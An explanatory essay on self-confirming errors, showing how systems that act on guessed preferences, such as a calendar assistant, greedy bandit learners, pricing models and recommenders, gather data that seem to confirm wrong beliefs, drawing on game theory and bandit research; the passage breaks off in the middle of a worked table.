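# Self-confirming errors when systems act on inferred preferences

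## How a wrong guess about a person can come to look right

Many computer systems act on guesses about what people want. A streaming service picks the next video, a shop decides which products to show first, and an AI assistant books meetings, drafts replies and decides how much to explain. The system then compares its guess with what the person does next. This is a weaker test than it seems, because the person is responding to a situation the system arranged. Acting on a mistaken belief about what someone wants can therefore produce data that agree with it, which is enough for the belief to survive as a *self-confirming error*.

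Psychologists described the problem long before these systems existed. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on human judgment, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) imagined a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip generously. He gives those customers his best service and they tip well, while the others get less of his attention and leave less money. His predictions have come true, so he trusts his judgment a little more.

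But good service might bring good tips from anybody. If so, the waiter would have seen the same pattern even if he had sorted his customers by tossing a coin. He doesn't know the *counterfactual outcome*, meaning what would have happened had he acted differently. Here, that is the tip a neglected table would have left after good service.

A waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well could test his judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth described an experiment in which he gives poor service to some customers he expects to be generous and good service to some he expects to be stingy. If the tips follow the service in both groups, his judgment is worthless. If the customers he picked as generous leave more even when he serves them badly, his judgment has some value. But if his judgment is good, he loses part of a tip from every generous customer he neglects, and learns only that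 he was right. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that understanding this dilemma would lead people to run the test. Skipping it can be reasonable for a waiter who already earns decent tips.

The waiter sees a tip from every table, but an employer can't observe how the applicants he rejected would have performed, as Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out. If most applicants could do the job, most of his hires will succeed however he chose them, and training and encouragement on the job will raise the success rate further. He then credits the good results to his own judgment. In a 1978 formal model of this process, the two psychologists found that people would develop and keep too much confidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

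Firms lose a great deal of information this way. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied applications for professional jobs at a large company. According to MIT Sloan, the company rejected roughly 95 percent of candidates on their résumés alone, so it never learned even how they would have done in an interview.

### The loop in four steps

Software that acts on guesses about a person goes round a loop with the same structure as the waiter's evening:

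1. It guesses. The result is an *inferred preference*: an estimate of what the person wants, drawn from behaviour or other data and not from a direct statement.
2. It acts on the guess, by showing, booking, buying, writing or leaving something out.
3. It observes how the person responds.
4. It updates the guess in the light of the response, and then acts again.

Suppose an office worker named Maya has an AI assistant that manages her calendar. In the first few weeks, she accepts several morning meetings because those are the times her colleagues happen to propose. The assistant infers that she prefers morning meetings, so it proposes a morning slot whenever someone asks to see her. Maya usually accepts, and each acceptance makes the assistant more confident in its guess. She would actually prefer to meet in the afternoon and keep her mornings for work that needs concentration, but no single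 morning meeting bothers her enough to object.

Every step here was reasonable taken singly. The mistake entered with the first guess, and the loop then protected it.

Whether a wrong guess comes to look right depends largely on what the system accepts as evidence in the third step. Even a stated yes answers only the question the system asked. If the assistant asks "Is ten o'clock all right?", Maya's yes means that ten is acceptable, but she might still prefer three. A purchase is stronger evidence than a click because the buyer spends money, though the buyer still chose from what the shop displayed. Clicks are plentiful and take little effort. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes how online platforms infer preferences from click rates and viewing time, and argues that this is unsafe because people often choose, on impulse, things they do not want.

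*Silent acceptance*, the absence of an objection, is the weakest evidence, though a system may count it as approval. People stay silent because they agree, but also because they are busy, did not notice, or think complaining is not worth the trouble. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found AI assistants carrying out their own earlier proposals after users had ignored them.

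Some designers require stronger evidence before a system stores a preference. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes an assistant that stores the wishes and limits people express in words, and does not treat the mere selection of an option as a preference. The voice assistant in *Jarvis* (2026) saves a personal fact only when the speaker explicitly states something lasting about themselves or asks it to remember; it keeps a spending limit for one evening only as part of that evening's errand. Under either rule, Maya's assistant would have stored nothing about mornings, because she only ever accepted invitations.

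### Wrong by what standard

Calling a guess wrong requires something to measure it against, and what the person chose will not always do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates revealed preferences, which are the preferences a person's behaviour shows, from informed ones. An *informed preference* is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. (Gabriel's version also requires the person to be rational, which brings in a dispute about what rationality demands. None of the cases below turns on it.)

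Suppose Maya accepts early meetings because she thinks her manager expects it, but the manager does not care. The assistant's guess that she prefers early meetings then fits her choices perfectly and still misses what she would want if she knew. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which students' preferences about their education rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and shifted once researchers corrected those beliefs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns against giving people whatever their clicks suggest, because the preferences behind the clicks may be misinformed, harmful, or merely adapted to circumstances.

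Even when a person knows everything relevant, their behaviour also leaves a lot about their goals undetermined. Gabriel points out that many different sets of goals could make any observed behaviour the best choice. Maya's acceptances fit a love of mornings, but they fit indifference about the time of day or a dislike of saying no just as well. Gabriel adds that behaviour is a reliable guide only to choices that people actually face. Gabriel had rare situations such as emergencies in mind, but a choice can also be rare because a system stopped offering it.

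### Three routes to false support

A wrong guess survives most simply when the system never tries the alternative. Maya's assistant offers only mornings, so it gathers no evidence about afternoons. It is right that she accepts morning meetings, but wrong in how it compares them with afternoon meetings, about which it has no data. A *greedy system*, which always takes the option it currently rates best and never experiments, is especially prone to this error because its current estimates determine which options it gets data on.

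*Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines an everyday case in which an assistant's stored notes describe a user as wanting short answers, so it leaves out warnings the user needed. The user cannot object because they do not know that a warning was left out. Reading the answer carefully does not help, since everything in it is true. The user carries on as before, and the assistant gets no sign that they still wanted warnings.

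Missing evidence can make a mistake worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that can be put in terms of loans. There are two types of applicant, and all of them would repay. The lender's model initially scores one type higher, and the lender lends only to that type. Everyone who gets a loan repays it. The lender then retrains the model on those loans. Because this simple model can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's, retraining pushes the rejected type's score as low as the model's settings allow. If the lender had seen how all the applicants would behave, the same model would have ended up scoring both types equally. The applicants don't change at any point in the example. The model gets worse because it is retrained only on the loans the lender made, all of which were repaid.

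The waiter had a different problem. He had a result for every table, but his own service had altered the results. When an action raises the measure used to confirm the guess behind it, the data can mislead even about the option the system chose. For example, a video service guesses that a viewer likes cooking shows, so it puts one in the most prominent place on the screen and starts it automatically. The viewer is busy making dinner and lets it run. The service records a long viewing time and concludes that the guess was good, although almost any programme in that position would have run just as long.

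Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that help bring about what they forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change people's surroundings, the changed surroundings produce new data, and developers use those data to train the next model.

A long record of accurate predictions does not necessarily show that a guess about a person is right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a predictor can match the outcomes it influences well enough to pass every statistical test of the match, yet explain none of the differences between people. Suppose a shop's staff put effort into each customer in proportion to the predicted chance that the customer will return, and that this effort alone decides who does. If the shop predicts a 50% chance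 for everyone, about half come back, as predicted, but the shop has learned nothing about any individual customer. If it had predicted with certainty that they would all return, that prediction would also have come true.

The waiter's prediction that a certain table would leave a large tip came true, but that did not make the people there generous, as he believed. They were the same people as before, and they had enjoyed good service. Sometimes, though, acting on a guess changes the person as well. A music service wrongly guesses that a listener likes ambient music and plays a lot of it. The listener puts up with it at first, then grows used to it, and after some months looks for it unprompted. The data are now accurate and the guess is correct. A guess that starts out false and becomes true because the system acts on it is a *self-fulfilling guess*.

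Einhorn and Hogarth complained that decision theory, by treating tastes as fixed, had obscured how people acquire and change them. One of their examples was a child who learns to dislike a vegetable after an unpleasant meal. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, raises the possibility that people with few opportunities come to want less because they have adapted to having less. In the same way, a system that withholds an option for long enough could produce the lack of interest it had predicted. It is unclear whether the person's later contentment should then count in the system's favour.

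These routes can combine. Maya's assistant might never offer an afternoon, and might put each morning meeting in her calendar in advance, so that declining takes more effort than accepting. After a year, she might have moved her concentrated work to the afternoons and come to want her meetings early. Her acceptances would look much the same whichever route produced them, and much the same as if she had preferred mornings from the beginning.

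### How this differs from confirmation bias

This may look like confirmation bias, which Nickerson defines in *Confirmation Bias* (1998) as "seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs". In the most familiar form of that bias, a person has the evidence but misreads it.

Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, tested this by showing Princeton students a film of a nine-year-old girl. Some students saw her in a poor urban neighbourhood and others in a wealthy suburb. Students who saw only this background rated her ability at about her grade level. Others then watched her take a school test, in a film that was the same for everyone. Those who believed she came from a wealthy home rated her well above her grade, those who believed she was poor rated her below it, and both groups cited the test as evidence. This is a single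 experiment, but it isolates the error in the students' judgement, because they never met the girl and could not have influenced her answers. Darley and Gross called the effect cognitive confirmation and distinguished it from behavioural confirmation, in which the observer's conduct draws out the expected behaviour, as the waiter's does.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes the same error mathematically, with a learner whose strong prior belief leads it to record bad outcomes as good ones. The bad outcomes do occur, so a learner that recorded them correctly would escape the error.

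Confirmation bias is harder to distinguish from a self-confirming error when it takes the form of a one-sided search. Nickerson describes experiments in which people had to discover the rule behind a series of three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tested only more series of even numbers. If the real rule was any three rising numbers, every test succeeded and they had no reason to drop the wrong guess. An assistant that offers only mornings does something very similar, but its search is narrow for a different reason. The people in the experiment were there to find the rule, and they could have tried an odd number without losing anything. The assistant's job is to book meetings that suit Maya, and the obvious way to do that is to offer the slot it thinks best, so it can get stuck on a wrong guess without being attached to it.

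Better reading of the evidence would have corrected the mistake Darley and Gross's students made, but it would do little for Maya. Even an impartial statistician who weighed every entry in her assistant's log correctly would find no evidence against morning meetings, because the log contains no afternoon meetings to compare them with. To get that evidence, the assistant would have to ask her or offer her an afternoon meeting.

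## Errors that persist because the alternative is never tried

A system's mistake about a person, like the one Maya's assistant makes, is a *self-confirming error* when three conditions hold together:

1. Given what the system believes, the option it takes is the best one for the person.
2. The belief correctly predicts the responses the system then observes.
3. The belief is false about an option the system does not try, and that option would serve the person better.

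Suppose the assistant estimates that Maya accepts 80% of morning invitations and would accept 50% of afternoon ones. The morning estimate is right, but she would accept 95% of afternoon invitations.

| | Assistant's belief | True rate | Expected acceptances in 200 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mornings | 0.80 | 0.80 | 160 |
| Afternoons | 0.50 | 0.95 | 190 |

The assistant offers mornings because it estimates their acceptance rate at 0.8, compared with 0.5 for afternoons. Over 200 offers, it expects 160 acceptances and gets about 160, give or take six or so by chance. The roughly 40 refusals also match its estimate. Afternoons would have brought about 190 acceptances, but the assistant can't tell from its log that it missed the extra 30.

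The belief about afternoons may just be the starting value the designers chose for options without data. The example also simplifies by using acceptance to measure how well a time suits Maya, since the third condition concerns her informed preference.

### From games to people

The definition adapts an idea from game theory. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player does the best they can given their beliefs about the others, and all those beliefs are correct, including beliefs about how the others would answer moves that nobody makes. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, weakened the second requirement so that beliefs need to be correct only about the play that occurs. Players can then repeat the same moves for ever without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine called this self-confirming "in the weak sense of not being inconsistent with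 the evidence".

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) illustrates this with a small game about taxes, simplified from a model by the economists Alesina and Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Under high redistribution the citizen doesn't invest, and the government's payoff is 1.5. The government believes that the citizen wouldn't invest under low redistribution either, which would leave it with only 1. In fact the citizen would invest, and the government would get 2. The government keeps redistribution high, so it never sees anything that contradicts its belief.

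A self-confirming equilibrium need not contain a mistake, since every Nash equilibrium also qualifies. The third condition above requires a mistake that harms the person. In the tax game, the government bears the loss from its own false belief. With Maya in the citizen's place, she spends her best working hours in meetings, while the assistant may lose nothing that its designers measure.

In a game with two players who both know the odds of any chance events, each self-confirming outcome of this kind is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, because the second player could plan a response to the untried move that would make the first player's belief true. The citizen, for instance, could plan never to invest, even under low redistribution. Fudenberg and Levine ask why anyone would do that, and the question has even more force for Maya, who is not playing against the assistant and has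 no plan to refuse afternoons. Her tastes correspond to what game theorists call "Nature", meaning chance and circumstance. When a player has to learn about Nature from experience, a self-confirming outcome may not be the outcome of any Nash equilibrium, even with only two players.

Some players can correct a false belief by reasoning, without testing it. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) studies players who know what their opponents want and can therefore work out how those opponents would respond to an untried move. A government that knew the citizen's payoffs could predict the investment. An assistant that knew what Maya wants could likewise predict that she would welcome afternoons, but the assistant is still trying to guess what she wants.

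A false belief is corrected sooner if it leads the system to try something. If the assistant wrongly thought that Maya loved meetings at seven in the morning, it would offer them, she would decline, and its estimate would fall. Fudenberg and Levine compared the two kinds of mistake in a simulation where a decision-maker chooses between a familiar option with a known payoff of 0 and a new option that yields either +1 or −1. In one run, the new option averaged +0.5, but the decision-maker initially expected −0.5 and never tried it, at either of the two levels of patience they simulated. When they reversed the signs, so that the decision-maker expected +0.5 from an option that averaged −0.5, it always eventually learned that the new option was worse. But even the more patient version spent less than half its time, with early periods weighted more heavily, on the better option.

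Pessimism did not always lead to a permanent mistake. The patient decision-maker expected −0.2 from an option that averaged +0.9, but tried it anyway and did almost as well as if it had known the truth. Mistaken pessimism tended to produce all-or-nothing results, depending on whether the decision-maker ever tried the option.

Fudenberg and Levine distinguish losses a player knows about from "unknowing losses", which the player could discover only by trying something else. Maya's 30 missing acceptances are unknowing losses. Such losses can be large among human players too. In laboratory bargaining games, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. The proposers' unknowing losses, mostly from offering more than they needed to, were three to five times what the responders knowingly gave up by rejecting offers.

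### When a greedy system gets stuck

In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) noted that very impatient learners play only "greedy" strategies, which maximise the immediate payoff, and can therefore settle into many different false beliefs. Computer scientists study the same behaviour in *bandit problems*, in which a system repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward only from the one it chose.

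In the standard example of failure, a greedy system tries each option once, and the best option happens to fail while a worse one succeeds. The best option's average is then zero. The worse option's average can never fall that low, so the system never goes back to the best one.

That example assumes that one option's results carry no information about another's, but they often do. A system's model may include the fact that acceptance changes smoothly over the day, or that people who dislike early meetings tend to like late ones. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out exactly when such knowledge keeps a greedy system from persisting in an error.

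In their basic model, each option has a fixed average reward, which the system observes with random noise. The system starts with a finite list of candidate accounts, each giving a value to every option, and the true account is on the list. It also has a few "warm-up" observations that it did not choose. In each later round, it finds the account with the smallest squared error on all the data so far and takes the option that account ranks first.

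Slivkins and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best option. A system succeeds if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and fails if its expected regret keeps growing in proportion to time.

Whether the error can persist depends on whether the list contains a *decoy*, a false account that ranks an inferior option first and gives that option its true value. A system that accepts the decoy chooses the inferior option, gets the results the decoy predicts, and has no reason to revise its account. In Maya's case, the true account puts mornings at 0.8 and afternoons at 0.95. The account that puts mornings at 0.8 and afternoons at 0.5 is a decoy because it ranks mornings first and gives their true value.

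Slivkins and colleagues call a problem *self-identifiable* when it has no decoys, meaning that learning the true value of any inferior option is enough to reveal that it is inferior. Maya's case would have this property if the assistant knew that her two acceptance rates add up to 1.75. Once it learned that her morning rate is 0.8, it could work out that her afternoon rate is 0.95 without ever offering an afternoon. Her case would also have this property if the assistant knew that everybody has some time of day at which they accept at least 90% of invitations. It could then conclude from a morning rate of 0.8 that mornings are not Maya's best time and, since there are only two options, that afternoons are.

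The first half of their main theorem covers problems without decoys. With K options and T₀ warm-up rounds, expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t), where O(log t) means a constant multiple of the logarithm of t. Γ is the smallest gap between any option's true value and a different value that some account on the list gives it. Because the logarithm grows more slowly than t, the average regret per round goes to zero.

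The proof considers a system that keeps choosing an inferior option. After enough tries, the option's average result is so close to its true value that accounts giving it any other value fit the data badly. The true account fits well, so with high probability the system no longer selects any account that is wrong about this option. In a problem without decoys, each of the remaining accounts ranks some other option higher, so the system stops choosing the inferior one.

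The second half of the theorem covers problems with a decoy. If the system starts with one warm-up observation of each option, there is a positive probability that it takes the option that is best under the decoy in every later round. This happens if the warm-up results for all the other options land close to the values the decoy gives them, and the running average of the chosen option stays close to its true value from then on. "Close" means within half of Γ, which Slivkins and colleagues now measure around the decoy instead of the truth. For every option, the decoy's value is then nearer to the data than any competing value, so the decoy fits best in every round. The two events are independent because they involve different observations, and each has a positive probability, so the probability that both happen is also positive.

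The chance of this error can be calculated for a simplified version of Maya's assistant that considers only the true account and the decoy, and has tried each time of day once. Morning results fit both accounts equally well, so only afternoon results can separate them. As long as Maya accepts, the true account fits better and the assistant keeps offering afternoons. But if she declines any of the first three afternoon offers, perhaps because of a dentist's appointment, her afternoon acceptance rate is closer to 0.5 than to 0.95, so the assistant switches to mornings and never offers afternoons again. Although Maya accepts 95% of afternoon offers, the probability that she declines at least one of the first three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

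"Untried" in the third condition therefore has to include options that a system tried a few times at the start and dropped after unlucky results.

Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost every instance of several standard families of bandit problem, though the harm they do varies. In one family, rewards form a hill with a single peak, as Maya's acceptance might over the hours of the day. The decoy in their proof moves the peak by one small step, so a system that mistakes it for the truth may lose very little. In another family, the only assumption is that similar options have similar rewards, and the system can get stuck on almost any inferior option, including a very poor one.

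Richer feedback removes a decoy only if the decoy and the true account predict different feedback for the option the system actually takes. Slivkins and colleagues extended their theorem to systems that observe more than a reward, and in that setting a decoy has to match everything the system sees. If people who prefer afternoons take noticeably longer to accept a morning meeting, an assistant that records response times and knows about this pattern could discover its mistake from mornings alone. If they accept as quickly as people who prefer mornings, recording the times doesn't help.

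The theorem guarantees only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero. The general lower bound is e raised to the power −O(K/Γ²), which can be tiny. With two options and a gap of 0.05, for example, K/Γ² is 800. The real probability may be far higher, as it is for the simplified assistant, but the theorem doesn't show that most greedy systems fail. Expected regret grows in proportion to time because the systems that get stuck keep losing the same amount each round, however few they are. More warm-up data can make a bad start less likely.

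### When varied situations help

So far, Maya's assistant has faced the same decision repeatedly. Real requests differ in length, urgency and who is asking, and this variety sometimes lets a greedy system correct its errors.

Suppose Maya dislikes morning meetings because they break up a long stretch of free time. Some of her mornings are already broken up by other appointments. The assistant could learn how much she minds losing an unbroken stretch by offering meetings on both kinds of morning. If her afternoons are usually broken up anyway, it could then infer that afternoon meetings would suit her better before offering her one.

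Slivkins and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for *linear contextual bandits*, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation and the option, and all options share the same unknown weights. If each option's features vary in enough independent ways, and independently of the other options' features, then any rule the system follows will produce enough independent equations to solve for every weight, which rules out every decoy. In principle, slight variation around one typical situation is enough.

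The rescue fails if the weight that matters never affects the options the system takes. Maya may like afternoons for reasons unrelated to free stretches or anything else that varies between mornings. Only afternoon offers have the feature "being in the afternoon", so the assistant could book mornings of every length, with any amount of notice, without learning that feature's weight. Slivkins and colleagues constructed a decoy of this kind, which has every other weight right but reverses the sign of the one that never affects the options taken.

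Variety also helps much less when the system can't assume that rewards follow a formula such as a weighted sum. If it knows only that similar options in similar situations bring similar rewards, decoys return in almost every case, because morning results are then weak evidence about very different options. Slivkins and colleagues note that some large experiments with greedy systems have confirmed the need to explore, while others have found that greedy choice does well. Whether a particular assistant avoids the error depends on whether its morning data are informative about afternoons, which its designers may not know.

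### Incomplete learning in prices and bids

Researchers in pricing and control met the same problem decades earlier and called it *incomplete learning*. Suppose a shop is unsure which of two demand curves describes its visitors. On the first, everyone would take the product for free, and the share who buy falls by ten percentage points for each dollar added to the price. On the second, 75% would take it for free, and the share falls by five points per dollar. At $5, both curves predict that half the visitors will buy.

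If the shop believes the first curve, it charges $5 because that appears to be the best price. Half the visitors buy, so it earns $2.50 per visitor, as expected. But if the second curve is the true one, a price of $7.50 would have earned about $2.81. In that case the first curve is a decoy, and the shop can't detect the error from its sales figures because it charges only $5, the one price at which the two curves agree.

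In 2012, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi studied a seller in this position who has two possible demand models and updates its beliefs after every customer. They found that always charging the price that currently looks best can leave the seller permanently unsure which model is true. Thirty years earlier, Lai and Robbins had found a similar failure in control problems, where someone repeatedly adjusts an input to bring an output to a target. If the controller always acts on its latest estimates, the input can settle too early. Later observations then all come from nearly the same setting and reveal little about what other settings would do.

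The economist Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a decision-maker who experiments optimally can stop learning before finding the truth, as Mohammadi (2026) points out in *Learning to bid and bundle*. Trying an option has a downside, and after a run of bad results another try may not be worth it.

Mohammadi's own study contains an especially clear trap, because one of the choices produces no information. A simulated online florist bids for advertising clicks on a search engine. If it bids nothing, some shoppers still find the shop through ordinary search results, so it keeps selling flowers. But it learns nothing about how many more shoppers a bid would have brought.

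In one test, Mohammadi had the florist start out believing there was only a 2% probability that clicks respond well to bids, although in fact they did. A planner that treated its best estimate as the truth never placed a bid, and every season it gave up more than half the revenue a fully informed seller would have earned.

Mohammadi compared it with an agent that draws one possible market at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts as if that market were real. When the agent drew once per season, it placed its first bid after fifty seasons on average, as a 2% chance per season implies. Drawing a new market every period cut the wait to about three seasons.

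The planner's habit was not always harmful. In a strong market, without the pessimistic starting belief, it earned about $11 less than a fully informed seller over 500 seasons, while the agent that drew every period earned about $25 less. The planner's plans kept it bidding there, so it got the information it needed without looking for it. Mohammadi cites a similar finding by den Boer and Zwart about shops that sell a limited stock season after season. The best price changes as the stock runs down, so a seller who always charges nearly the best price ends up trying many prices.

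### Why more data may not correct the error

Maya's assistant may not correct itself however long she uses it, because it sees her response to an afternoon only if it offers one. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) presents a theorem about a learner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the true account is among those the learner considers, then under standard technical conditions the weight on accounts that fit worse shrinks exponentially as observations come in. But the theorem assumes that the observations come from the same source whatever the learner does, whereas the assistant's offers affect what it observes.

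The assistant cannot tell the true account from the decoy using Maya's morning responses, however many it collects. Both accounts give her a 0.8 probability of accepting in the morning and a 0.2 probability of refusing, so neither response changes the odds between them. After 200 mornings, the assistant's estimate of her morning acceptance rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. After 200,000, the standard error would be about a tenth of a point, but the assistant would still know no more about her afternoons than it did on the first day.

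A more sophisticated model would not necessarily help either. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish self-confirming errors from errors caused by a model that leaves out the truth. A learner whose model includes the truth can still be wrong about situations that never produce data. The simplified assistant, for example, always had the true account on its list. A new model trained on the same log would be missing the same data.

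The assistant needs data from meetings it did not book itself. If a colleague proposes three o'clock on a Tuesday without asking the assistant, it may learn more about afternoons than it would from a year of its own bookings. Accidents like this are probably the main reason many real errors of this type do not last.

Small accidents can also mislead analysts. Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 paper on the Lucas critique describes two countries that both grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves all its money to the other. Analysts see that a country without monopolies gets no investment and conclude that monopolies are worth granting. But if both countries refused, the investor would have no better option and would invest in both, leaving each country better off.

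Maya's calendar could work the same way. When meetings fill her mornings, she has only the afternoon for concentrated work, so she turns down an occasional afternoon invitation. The assistant counts this as evidence that she doesn't want afternoon meetings. Moving all her meetings to the afternoon would suit her better, but one afternoon invitation in a week full of morning meetings doesn't test that.

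Errors are even harder to discover when doing so takes two unusual steps in a row. *Superstition and Rational Learning* illustrates this with a law from ancient Babylon that made accused people leap into the river. Those who drowned were considered guilty, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law relied on a false belief that the river spares the innocent. People could test a rumour that lightning strikes criminals by committing a few crimes, but to test the belief about the river, someone would have to make a false accusation, which in the model is possible only after a crime. If crimes are rare, the knowledge is hardly worth the risk, so even patient and rational people may never acquire it.

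*Learning and Equilibrium*, a review by Fudenberg and Levine (2009), gives the arithmetic behind this, which also applies to a calendar assistant. Suppose the assistant experiments less over time, offering an afternoon with probability 1/t at its t-th decision. On average, it would still offer about six afternoons in its first 200 decisions, and the number would keep growing without limit. Now suppose Maya would most like an afternoon meeting held on a walk, and the assistant suggests a walk only when it is already offering an afternoon, again with probability 1/t. The chance of both at the t-th decision is 1/t², and these chances add up to less than 1.65 over all time, so on average the assistant would suggest an afternoon walk fewer than twice, however long Maya used it.

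## Training and test data shaped by the system's own choices

An assistant that offers Maya both mornings and afternoons can still get her preference wrong. Its log shows whether she accepted each invitation, but her answers depend on more than her taste in meeting times. If the assistant tends to propose mornings in weeks when she has little else to do, she will accept most of them, but she would have accepted almost any time in those weeks.

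A click is also an unclear sign of preference. Someone who clicks on the first film in a row of ten may like that film best, but they may also have clicked because it came first or because the other nine looked worse. The streaming service chose all ten films and their order using earlier guesses about the same person. Records like these are *confounded data*, meaning that the system's choice, or something that influenced it, also influenced the person's response.

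The logs are also selective. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) points out that they contain only items that an earlier version of the system showed, and that people's engagement then filters those items again. A model trained on the remaining items has to score a much wider range once it is in use.

### A recommender that learns from its own results

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied this problem in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using a simulation where they could know everyone's real tastes. They call it *algorithmic confounding* when a platform models people's behaviour without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it.

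In their model, the value of item *i* to user *u* has two parts:

V_ui = P_ui + Q_ui

P is the part of an item's value that the user can foresee, such as from a film's description, and Q is the part they discover only by watching. The platform observes neither. Users choose the item with the highest value of P multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position in the recommended list, so they pick the tenth item over the first only if its P is more than about 6.3 times as large. On average, users can foresee 98% of an item's value, so the recommender influences them mainly through the order of the list.

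Each simulated community had 100 users. At every step, ten new items appeared and each user consumed one item they had not consumed before. Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ranking the items:

- by overall popularity
- by matching the items' attributes to each user's profile (content filtering)
- by hidden patterns in who had chosen what (matrix factorisation)
- by the choices of people in the user's social network
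- at random
- by the items' true value to the user, which served as the ideal

Each method ran on two schedules. In one, the system collected data for 50 steps, trained once, and then made recommendations for another 50. In the other, it collected data for 10 steps and then retrained at each of the remaining 90, using all the data so far, including responses to its own recommendations.

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users' behaviour became by pairing each user with the one the algorithm represented as most similar. They calculated each pair's overlap, the number of items both had consumed divided by the number either had consumed, and compared it with the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, every method except random ranking raised overlap above the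 ideal level, and the excess grew with each cycle without a matching gain in value to users. Users who got less value, relative to the ideal, generally overlapped more with the user they were paired with.

Users' tastes stayed fixed throughout the simulation. Users consumed more of the same things because the recommender put those things at the top of their lists, and the next round of training used those choices as evidence of taste.

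In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description and ran it 400 times for each method. They got qualitatively similar results, with much more homogenisation under repeated training. But the finding depends heavily on how researchers pair the users. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe first pairing them by their true preferences, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. With users paired that way, matrix factorisation and content filtering made them less alike than the ideal recommender did.

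Both results could be true, because a recommender that groups people wrongly may give similar items to people with different tastes and different items to people with similar tastes. The overlap within its groups would then look like evidence that the grouping was correct. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, so that the comparison didn't depend on the algorithm's measure of similarity. They again found more overlap than under ideal recommendations for every method except random ranking.

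Whether recommenders appear to narrow consumption also depends on when it is measured. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated periodic retraining of recommenders with purchase data from Amazon and listening data from the music site Last.fm. In comparisons at the end of the simulation, users who accepted recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption. But when the researchers held the acceptance rate fixed and tracked users over time, individual variety fell with every recommender they tried. The recommenders may not account for the whole decline, because the simulated users' independent choices also favoured popular items and things they had chosen before.

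### Confounding that engineers introduce

A platform should be in a good position to correct for its own influence, since its software made every recommendation and could record the reasons. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) at the online advertising company Criteo explain how ordinary engineering wastes this advantage.

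According to their analysis, a team can safely leave a feature out of its model, even one that affects clicks, if the system that produced the training log also ignored that feature. If that system used the feature to choose its recommendations, leaving it out biases the model. An unchanged training method that worked last week can therefore fail this week if the system producing the log has started using the feature.

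Merkov and colleagues illustrate this with a team that retrains its system daily on the previous day's log. The team starts with random recommendations and trains a model on one feature of the user. That works well, so the team adds a second feature, and the next model works even better. The team then decides that the second feature isn't worth the engineering effort and goes back to using only the first. But the latest log comes from a system that used both features, so the new model is wrong about some recommendations and the click rate drops. A day later the click rate recovers, because the log now comes from a system that used only one feature.

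In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a system to different groups of users. Suppose version A uses one feature, version B uses two, and the company trains both on their combined log. Version B's choices keep adding confounded data to version A's training, so version A performs worse for as long as the test runs. The company might then reject a simple version that would have done better alone. Training each version on its own log avoids the problem but leaves each with less data.

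Dividing the work between teams can have the same effect. One team might predict whether a person will click on an advertisement, while another predicts whether someone who clicks will buy. The system multiplies the two predictions and shows the advertisement with the highest result. If the teams use different features, each model is trained on data selected partly using features that the model lacks. This can happen even when both teams follow good statistical practice, because the second team has data only on people who clicked and so has good reason to use fewer features.

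When two parts of a system make separate decisions, Merkov and colleagues recommend fitting one model with all the relevant features, then using it to find the best policy simple enough to run. Their evidence comes from simulations with two features and ten possible recommendations, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much real systems lose.

### Two thousand offers to Maya

Leaving out a feature can reverse an assistant's conclusion about what someone wants. Suppose an earlier version of Maya's assistant checked how busy each week looked. It chose partly at random, offering a morning with probability 0.9 in quiet weeks and 0.1 in busy ones. After 2,000 offers, its log looks like this:

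| | Mornings offered | Mornings accepted | Afternoons offered | Afternoons accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet weeks | 900 | 855 (95%) | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Busy weeks | 100 | 65 (65%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All weeks | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 1,000 | 910 (91%) |

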